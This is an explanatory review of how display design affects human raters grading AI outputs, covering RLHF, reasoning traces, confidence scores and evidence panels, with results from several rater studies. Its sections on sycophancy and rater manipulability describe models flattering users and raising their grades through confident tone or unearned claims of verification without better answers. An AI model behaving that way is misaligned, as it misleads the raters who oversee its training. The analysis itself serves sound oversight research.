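# What human evaluators should be shown when they grade AI outputs

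## How people grade AI outputs and how a display is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. That alone does not make them helpful or safe, so developers ask people, called raters, to grade what the models write. The display is everything on a rater's screen during grading. It may hold only a question and an answer, or it may also include the model's reasoning, a confidence score, passages from sources, or a rival answer. Any of these additions can help a rater find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. A good display lets raters judge accurately, helps them notice flattery, and gives a model little chance of getting approval its answers do not deserve. Developers have little research to help them choose a display. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025)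 calls the design of such interfaces "more of an art than a science".

### Where the grades go

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a single number. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is

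P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. No human reads most of those answers. If raters systematically preferred something for a bad reason, the reward model can learn to prefer it too.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert explains that for mathematics and similar subjects, developers can train directly on an automatic check of the answer. Human raters matter most where no such check exists, so their judgement is also hardest to verify there. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the method assumes three things: that the rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the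 true signal when they disagree. The display most directly affects whether the second assumption holds.

Developers also use grades to compare finished models. On the public website LMArena, visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional work, experts in the relevant occupation rank pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model.

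A third use is checking safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how specialists inside and outside a company try to get harmful outputs from a model before release, which is called red teaming, and how the company reports the findings in a public system card. Someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners describe the difficulty of deciding whether to count every response in which the model went along with a dangerous request or only those with accurate, usable instructions. Raters may lack the expertise to tell whether instructions would work.

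### Why the rater often cannot check

Many raters need help from the display because they can't quickly work out the right answer themselves. Some lack the training, and others lack the time. In *GDPval*, a single comparison took experts more than an hour on average. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that checking gets harder as models take on harder tasks. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues described in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

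Agents, models that take actions such as editing files or placing orders, are harder to grade because the finished output may not show what went wrong along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore argues that people must supervise agents while they run.

### One wrong answer in eight displays

In an invented example, a model has to calculate how fast a solid ball is moving at the bottom of a ramp 1.4 metres high, after starting from rest and rolling without slipping. The model answers 4.1 metres per second, but the right answer is 4.4. It correctly allowed for the energy that goes into spinning the ball, but used the moment of inertia of a hollow shell (⅔mr²) instead of a solid ball's (⅖mr²). The rater studied physics at school and remembers conservation of energy, but has forgotten both formulas.

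In the answer-alone display, the rater sees only the question and "4.1 metres per second". The speed is plausible for a ball on a low ramp, but nothing else on the screen gives the rater a reason to believe or doubt it.

A **reasoning trace**, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Here, the model might set up the energy equation, write down ⅔, recheck its arithmetic, find it correct and finish. The error is visible, but it is on one line out of forty, and the model's written checks don't address it. The trace also may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

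**Trace summary.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something closer to a summary than to the raw trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) imitated this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by having a second model condense each trace to under 250 words. A summary of the ball solution might accurately report that the model applied conservation of energy, allowed for rotation and got 4.1, but leave out the ⅔.

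A **post-hoc explanation** is a justification written after the answer is fixed, sometimes by another model. Palod and colleagues gave a model the question and the answer and told it to "explain why this predicted answer is correct", whether or not the answer was correct. In the ball example, such a prompt encourages the model to write a tidy derivation that ends at 4.1.

**Confidence score.** The screen adds "82% confident". One way to get such a number is to run the model many times and count how often it reaches the same verdict; Jain and colleagues ran theirs 50 times per item. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Even a calibrated score doesn't show where an error is, and the score on this question will be high if the model uses the same wrong formula on nearly every run.

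**Source evidence.** The rater sees search results or quoted passages, perhaps a textbook table that lists ⅖ for a solid sphere and ⅔ for a thin shell. A rater who sees only the answer beside this evidence still has to redo the calculation, but one who also sees the trace can easily spot the mismatch. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Because these parts are separate, the researchers could show raters the evidence while hiding the assistant's assessment of it.

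**Two outputs side by side.** The rater sees 4.1 and 4.4 and picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Because the answers differ, the rater can tell that at least one is wrong. But the rater only judges which is better. If the second answer were 5.2, the speed of a ball that slides without rolling, both answers would be wrong, and the rater's choice could still enter the training data as a preference.

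**Opposing arguments.** The rater reads a case for 4.1 and a case against it. Palod and colleagues had one model write both. In the ball example, the case against might name the shell formula, which would settle the question, or it might only list common mistakes in such calculations. Correct answers also get a case against them. The paper's sample item is a calculus problem that the model solved correctly, and the case against its answer raises possible mistakes that the model didn't make. Debate uses two AIs that argue for opposing answers, while consultancy uses a single AI that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

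### Setting up a test

To test whether a display helps, researchers need answers whose correctness they know and raters who don't know which answers are correct. The raters also need to know enough about the subject to follow an explanation. Palod and colleagues took questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would recognise the concepts but could rarely solve the problems.

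Each participant saw one of five randomly assigned displays: the answer alone, a trace, a summary, a post-hoc explanation, or arguments for and against. Everyone judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, so careless clicking reduced their pay. Four of the questions were the same for every participant, so the displays can be compared on identical material. Participants also reported whether they could solve each problem, because a rater who already knows the answer can ignore the rest of the display.

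The answer-alone group is the baseline. A display helps only to the extent that raters do better with it than without it.

### Why accuracy misleads

The correct-acceptance rate is the share of right answers that raters accept, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Subtracting the second from the first gives discrimination, which measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for a rater who accepts everything or rejects everything, and 100 percentage points for one who never errs.

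The names vary between papers. Palod and colleagues write "correct judgment" and "misjudgment". Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), who study people taking advice from AI, borrow "hit" and "false alarm" from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signal from noise. In their paper, *Beyond AI advice*, a hit means accepting correct advice. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with people checking AI-assisted work, a hit instead means catching an error.

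Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on the model. If the model is right with probability p, then

accuracy = p × (correct-acceptance rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-acceptance rate).

In an invented example, raters accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones with display A, and 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones with display B.

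| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| Wrong answers caught | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the model is right half the time | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 84% | 60% |

When the model is right half the time, raters are equally accurate with both displays, although they catch twice as many errors with B. When the model is right 90% of the time, A appears far better, even though the raters behave exactly as before and only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would then score 90%, higher than raters using either display, but would catch no errors.

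A and B also score the same on discrimination, but raters say yes more readily with A. Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 answers from the better model, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Raters using A accept 70 wrong answers and reject 90 right ones, while raters using B accept 40 and reject 360. Moving from A to B therefore catches 30 more errors but rejects 270 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer. That is probably not the case for a recipe website, but it may well be for drug doses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance on AI as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A stricter definition of over-reliance also requires that people do worse with the AI's advice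 than they would have done alone, which a study can establish only if it measures them unaided.

Simple subtraction also has the weakness that it gives no extra weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Signal detection theory has another measure of sensitivity, d′, that does, and by that measure A is somewhat ahead (0.76 against 0.51). Subtraction is easier to read, and anyone can compute it from a study that reports both rates. But a small gap in discrimination between two displays with very different acceptance rates should be treated with caution.

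Some studies instead report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust". This figure also depends on the model's accuracy. For display A, it is 44% when the model is right half the time and 8% when it is right 90% of the time.

### Sycophancy and manipulability

Suppose a student asks the ball question and mentions getting 4.1, and the model agrees, though it would otherwise have answered 4.4. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or good judgement do not support it. Acceptance rates capture this example because 4.1 is wrong, but not lavish praise for a weak poem or encouragement for a reckless business plan, where there is no answer key. Lambert observes that developers often do not think to include such biases in the criteria they give raters. A rater may therefore notice the flattery and still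 reward it.

Rater manipulability is how far a model can raise its grades without improving its answers. Suppose a model keeps its answer at 4.1 but adds a confident tone, a cleaner layout and a sentence claiming to have verified the result. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60%, the model has gained 20 percentage points without improving its answer. A false-acceptance rate from a fixed set of answers does not capture this, because no one wrote those answers to exploit the display. But a model trained on grades is rewarded for whatever raises them. Jain and colleagues warn that when raters cannot evaluate the work, training may reward behaviour that only looks good. The model need not state anything false to raise its grade. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it.

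### Whose conversation is it?

Some raters judge answers to their own questions, as visitors to LMArena do, and ChatGPT users when they pick which of two responses they prefer. Others are third parties who judge what a model wrote to somebody else, such as the paid participants who checked sentences from Google's Gemini in a study by Jain and colleagues.

Users know best what they wanted, but Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that their choices lack quality control, because users have no obligation to choose carefully and a company cannot insert test questions with known answers into their private conversations. Their model gives each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If a proportion p of people would prefer the first response, the user picks it with probability ½ + η(p − ½). A user with η = 1 therefore follows the population's preferences, and a user with η = 0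 chooses at random.

A company can train and monitor third-party raters, but the raters have to infer what the user needed. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, the two human annotators saw the dialogue, the final answer and the open browser tabs, but not the original task. The simulated user, itself an AI model, rated the same work against the full need it had been given. A separate AI judge, like the annotators, rated the work from outside the conversation.

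The difference matters especially for sycophancy. Unlike a third party, a student who already believes in 4.1 has a reason to like an answer that agrees. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also grade the responses, an open question he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman. Separating the two jobs might reduce the reward for flattery, but it makes long conversations hard to grade, because someone has to choose a response before the prompt writer can write the next message.

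## Experiments that add the model's reasoning to its answer

If the rater of the ball problem also sees the forty lines of reasoning behind "4.1 metres per second", they might notice the shell formula. They might instead see an energy equation, tidy algebra and a line of rechecked arithmetic, and conclude that the writer knows physics. Raters should accept fewer wrong answers if visible steps help them check, but more answers of every kind if the steps merely look like competent work.

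The second possibility worried researchers before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In a 2021 study of earlier AI systems, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain why step-by-step text in particular might have this effect. They argue that it resembles how people set out their own thinking, so readers credit the system with a mind that reasons. Readers who also believe that this mind knows more than they do then have a reason to defer to it. The argument is not based on an experiment, and Lack and colleagues do not claim that reasoning text always increases deference.

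### Five displays on the same exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested the question directly with their entrance-exam problems. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of the five displays. DeepSeek R1, a model whose raw reasoning is public, wrote the answers and the traces, and two other models wrote the summaries and the post-hoc explanations. The researchers expected a session to last about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes for each of the eight problems.

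| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people told right answers from wrong ones as well with the trace as with arguments for and against, and far better with either than with the answer alone. With the trace, they accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, whereas a purely persuasive display would have raised both rates. These results contradict the paper's conclusions that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments improve people's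 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the summary both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues report that only the two-sided arguments had this effect. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, by 3.8 points.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47.3% with the answer alone, the highest of the five conditions. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation and 41.9% with the trace. Yet the paper's introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. A footnote attributes the high figure for the answer alone to the participants' limited knowledge.

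None of these differences is reliable, because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. The trace's 14.8-point advantage over the answer alone has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 30 points. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it treats every judgement as independent although each person made eight.

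The trace and the two-sided arguments differ mainly in how readily raters accepted answers. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, raters with traces would accept 675 of the 900 right answers and 54 of the 100 wrong ones. Raters with two-sided arguments would accept 609 of the right answers and 47 of the wrong ones. Switching from the trace to the arguments would catch seven more errors but reject 66 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than nine times the harm of a wrong rejection.

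A simple model shows how checking and persuasion could both be at work. Suppose that raters find the flaw in a share d of the wrong answers and reject those, and that they accept a share a of everything else. If they never imagine a flaw in a right answer, then

correct-acceptance rate = a

false-acceptance rate = a × (1 − d).

The table gives a = 60% and d = 10% for the answer alone, and a = 75% and d = 28% for the trace. On this reading, the trace nearly tripled the share of errors that people noticed, but it also made them more likely to accept answers in which they noticed no error. The two effects cancelled out, so the false-acceptance rate did not change. For the two-sided arguments, a = 68% and d = 31%, so people noticed about as many errors as with the trace but were less likely to accept answers in which they noticed none. These numbers are only illustrative, because real raters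 do imagine flaws, but they show that a display can carry information without changing the false-acceptance rate.

After each judgement, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and the traces only 56.5%, although the trace was the only text the model wrote while working out its answer. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The paper's percentages imply that discrimination was about 5 points when people found the trace helpful and about 30 when they did not, so nearly all of the trace's value came from traces that readers did not find helpful. Perhaps the model writes muddled traces when it has trouble with a question, and readers noticed the muddle. But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer,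 so they may instead have marked down traces in which they had found a mistake. The pattern reversed for the two-sided arguments, where discrimination was about 27 points when people found the arguments helpful and about 2 when they did not.

### Trivia, logic questions and medical scans

Other researchers have compared an answer alone with an answer plus reasoning, on different material and usually with a tidier explanation than a raw trace. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults yes-or-no trivia questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that mislead people.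 To produce the explanations, the researchers had asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Both the method and the result closely resemble those of Palod and colleagues for one-sided explanations.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer followed 62.5% of its right answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong ones with the correct option. Among people who also saw a written explanation from the AI, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the reasoning clearly helped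 with both kinds of answer, although people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel of a pattern. Showing an explanation made people no more accurate than showing the answer alone. Recovery from wrong answers was 16.2%, the lowest of the displays, though the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's answer first and then an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap over the picture. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding the explanation left accuracy at 48.8% but raised people's confidence. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare words with words more easily than words with shapes. They also used different models for the two kinds of task,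 so the explanations may have been better for one than the other.

Developers often hire experts, rather than students or online workers, to grade difficult work. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of several displays for 20 patient cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists being better able to spot the model's errors.

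The breakdown of the results suggests that the reasoning mainly made radiologists follow correct diagnoses more consistently. They did so 90.8% to 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 81.2% to 90.1% of the time without it. The reasoning made almost no difference to how often they followed wrong diagnoses, which was 30.4% of the time with it and either 25.0% or 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the few accompanying words were accurate. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), so part of the gain may have come from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases in which every display was equally right or equally wrong, the benefit of reasoning was no longer statistically significant, though that restriction also removed some of the cases where help mattered most.

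Except on the LSAT questions, seeing the model's reasoning mostly led people to accept more right answers and did little to make them reject wrong ones. Showing it is therefore much more useful to a developer worried mainly about raters rejecting good answers than to one worried about raters missing mistakes.

### Finding the flawed step

Whether a rater accepts an answer shows only roughly whether the rater checked it, so some researchers plant an error in the reasoning and ask people to find it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then put a single false premise or miscalculation into some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors and later said which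 format they preferred.

| Format | Preferred overall | Sound traces wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step trace chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

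People liked plans best, but with a plan they located little more than half of the errors. With the plain trace, they located nearly all of them and raised the fewest false alarms. Ordered subproblems, the format that most people named as best for locating errors, produced the most false alarms. A developer who chooses a display by asking raters what they like could easily choose a bad one.

The exact ranking is less certain. Each person judged each format once in this task, and only some of the traces contained an error, so every percentage rests on roughly 25 judgements. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8%, for example, are consistent with 2 cases out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The majority-vote format is an ordinary step-by-step trace with a score for how often repeated runs agreed. There is no obvious reason why adding a score would hide a fifth of the errors, so chance probably explains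 some of that gap. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, some sound and some not, so they could have found errors by comparing them, which a rater with a single trace cannot do.

Better layout may still help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates the same flawed solutions to school mathematics problems in four layouts. Participants located 66.1% of the errors with ordinary text. The other three layouts coloured the key numbers and let participants move through the solution as separate steps, as lines of code or as a diagram. With these, participants located between 79.3% and 85.2% of the errors and took no longer. The study can't show how often people saw errors that were not there, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A participant who rejected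 every solution without reading it would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any of the four groups did.

The two studies tested different kinds of structure. Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, and structure hurt. A plan or a template adds text that the rater must read and may wrongly suspect. Structure helped in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which kept the steps the same and changed how the screen presented them. Together, the results suggest asking the model for a plain derivation and using the interface to organise it.

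### What the rater knows and where the error lies

Before participants judged each problem, Palod and colleagues asked them whether they knew the answer, might work it out with more time, or could not solve it. They reported the share of correct judgements for each of these three groups.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
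| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best when they saw only the model's answer. They had already written down their own, so they just had to compare the two. A long trace or a list of objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct view. But the groups in this column are tiny (the percentages are consistent with counts as small as 8 out of 13), and people placed themselves in the groups, so the whole pattern could be luck.

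The other two columns are harder for the persuasion account to explain. The trace raised accuracy by 12 points among people who could not solve the problem and gave them the lowest false trust of any display, whereas a trace that worked mainly by looking competent should have harmed them most. These participants had studied the subjects at school and could follow a derivation that they could not have produced. A trace probably helps such raters most, because a rater who has already solved the problem has little to gain from it, and one who cannot follow the steps can judge it only by impression. Palod and colleagues deliberately recruited nobody who could not follow the steps, so their results don't cover a rater who reads, for example, a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

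Following the steps also takes time, and the traces in the planted-error experiments were short. Those of Lim and colleagues averaged fewer than four steps, and those of Zhou and colleagues had between four and seven, with no time limit. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described raw traces as too long and repetitive, and lost track when a model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. They checked steps against outside information, such as a browser search, or what they already knew. A rater who is paid by the item has a strong reason not to finish a long trace, and a half-read trace can still leave an impression of hard work. Shortening the text is not enough by itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations from a fact-checking assistant made people faster but also too willing to rely on it.

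How often readers notice an error in a model's reasoning depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to read an AI's reasoning about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. Each person saw one case. Some of the texts were sound, and the researchers had put a flaw into the others. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts, so the rates for flawed texts exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 54, 51 and 24 points. Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing in the text marks them, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that an AI judge found in unedited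 reasoning from six models.

Readers who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Readers who noticed a flaw rated their trust at 1.99.

Kim and colleagues saw the effect of visible errors by accident. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Counting answers with and without links to sources together, people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% of those with none. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions might account for part of the drop. But the result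 fits what Park and colleagues found, and it suggests that reasoning helps raters when the evidence against a wrong answer is on the page, and persuades them to accept the answer when that evidence is elsewhere.

By that rule, the ball problem is a hard case. The trace states a false formula plainly, with no contradiction or gap, so the rater has to know or look up the right one. Seeing ⅔ could alert a rater who half remembers that a solid ball and a hollow shell have different formulas, but a rater who never learned this would find every line consistent with the one before.

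Park and colleagues also varied the tone of each text, adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely" without changing the content. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages appear to include the sound texts, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Still, a few confident words were enough to reduce scrutiny, and a model can add them without improving its reasoning. Tone had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that when users discussed personal problems with a chatbot, displaying its supposed thoughts changed how much they trusted it and how empathetic they found it. Such impressions could affect grades for conversations that have no answer key.

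### Whether an unfaithful trace can still help

Many researchers want to know not only whether a trace helps people judge an answer, but also whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows how the model reached that answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can identify even a small part of that process, namely which earlier sentence influenced a later one.

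They defined influence by experiment. Take a trace with sentences s₁, s₂ and so on, and choose a target sentence sₜ. Delete one earlier sentence, s_c, keep all the others, and have the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, s_c influenced sₜ. In symbols, with M for the model and q for the question,

s_c → sₜ if and only if M(q, s₁…sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁…sₜ₋₁ without s_c).

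The researchers switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result, and used a second AI to compare the meanings. They then showed 80 university graduates a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither more time nor a technical education helped. Pooling people's answers helped only a little, since the most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions. Accuracy was 37.8% for traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, below chance, for traces from Qwen-3.

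An example shows why the task is difficult. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The question also gives the sprint length, so the model didn't need the sentence that repeated it. Without the filler phrase, the model wrote something else. The test therefore measures which sentences affect what the model writes later, and these are not always the ones that support its conclusion. Someone reading a human mathematician's notes might fail a similar test and still follow the proof.

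The models had also solved every problem correctly, so the experiment does not measure how well people find errors. Its narrower lesson is that a rater who reads a trace and thinks they can see how the model thought is probably mistaken.

A trace need not be faithful to help a rater who only has to judge the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates a faithful trace, which reflects what the model relied on, from a valid one, whose steps are correct. Suppose the model guessed 4.4 metres per second from memory and then wrote a correct derivation that played no part in the guess. The trace is unfaithful, but the rater can check every line, and together the lines prove the answer, so validity is enough for this purpose. The results of Palod and colleagues offer some support. A separate model wrote their one-sided explanations after the fact, so the explanations could not have recorded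 how the answer was produced. Discrimination was still 16.0 points with them, against 6.2 for the answer alone, although people also accepted wrong answers slightly more often.

A valid derivation guarantees a right answer, but a right answer can also come with an invalid derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose training included only valid reasoning traces for school mathematics. On familiar problems, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid traces, so a rater who rejected every answer with a faulty step would have rejected those right answers too. Instructions to raters should therefore specify whether to grade the answer or the reasoning, because a single grade for both will mark down some right answers.

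Faithfulness matters again when the grade depends on why the model gave its answer. If the model in the ball example agrees with the student's 4.1 to please the student, its trace might never mention that figure and might contain only a tidy derivation with the wrong formula. A careful rater could catch the physics error but couldn't tell from the trace that the model made it to please the student. The experiments here show that reasoning can help people judge whether an answer is right, but none included a case like this, so they leave open whether reasoning helps anyone notice sycophancy.

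## Experiments that add confidence scores, verdicts or source evidence

A rater who never learned that solid and hollow balls have different formulas can read all forty lines of the ball solution and find nothing wrong. Other additions to the screen might help. A low confidence score could prompt the rater to look harder, a second AI could check the answer and give a verdict, or a textbook passage could supply the missing formula. The passage would let the rater judge the solution for themselves, while they could only trust or distrust a score or a verdict.

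### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three things. A model can attach a number to its own answer, such as "82% confident". It can also express confidence in words, such as "certainly" or "I think". And a separate AI assistant that checks the answer can attach a number to its verdict. The graded model controls its own number and wording but not the assistant's score, so training could teach it to express more confidence in both if raters rewarded that.

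The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which researchers call self-reported or verbal confidence. Developers with access to a model's internals can read the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Another method is to count how often repeated runs agree, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checking assistant. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the assistant's verdict, and its share of the remaining runs became the confidence score. Since the assistant could only call a sentence accurate or inaccurate, the score could not fall below 50%.

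These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer, and so can a single method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability, in different contexts, of answers that five small open models had given to quiz and exam questions. The average was 15% when the answers followed the bare question and 73% when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. Raters can't interpret a score like "73% confident" without knowing how the developer obtained it.

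### What calibration does and doesn't provide

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. An error of zero is perfect.

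A score can have low calibration error and still not be useful. If a model is right on 90% of questions and marks every answer "90%", its calibration error is zero, but the score doesn't help a rater decide which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This figure, called AUROC, is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

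Even a calibrated score that ranks answers well can't help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones when they share the same score. Suppose 1,000 answers are all marked 82%, and 820 of them are right. A rater who uses only the score will, on average, accept the same share of the right answers as of the wrong ones. To do better, the rater needs information that the score does not contain.

### How informative self-reported confidence is

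*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's self-reported confidence is a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. In four models that answered questions without step-by-step reasoning, self-reported confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 51% to 68%, where 50% is chance. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 62% to 80%. One model reported a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test.

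Across the eight models Kumaran tested, self-reports predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an average AUROC 16 points higher. When Kumaran statistically removed what the self-reports shared with the word probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer but no longer predicted correctness. So if the ball-problem model reports 95%, the rater learns mainly that the model is unlikely to change its answer of 4.1.

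The four models that reasoned before answering showed the same pattern, but their self-reports were better than word probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. The probability of a final answer may not reflect doubts that appeared earlier in the reasoning. With such models, a self-report may be as good as word probabilities, even if neither is very good.

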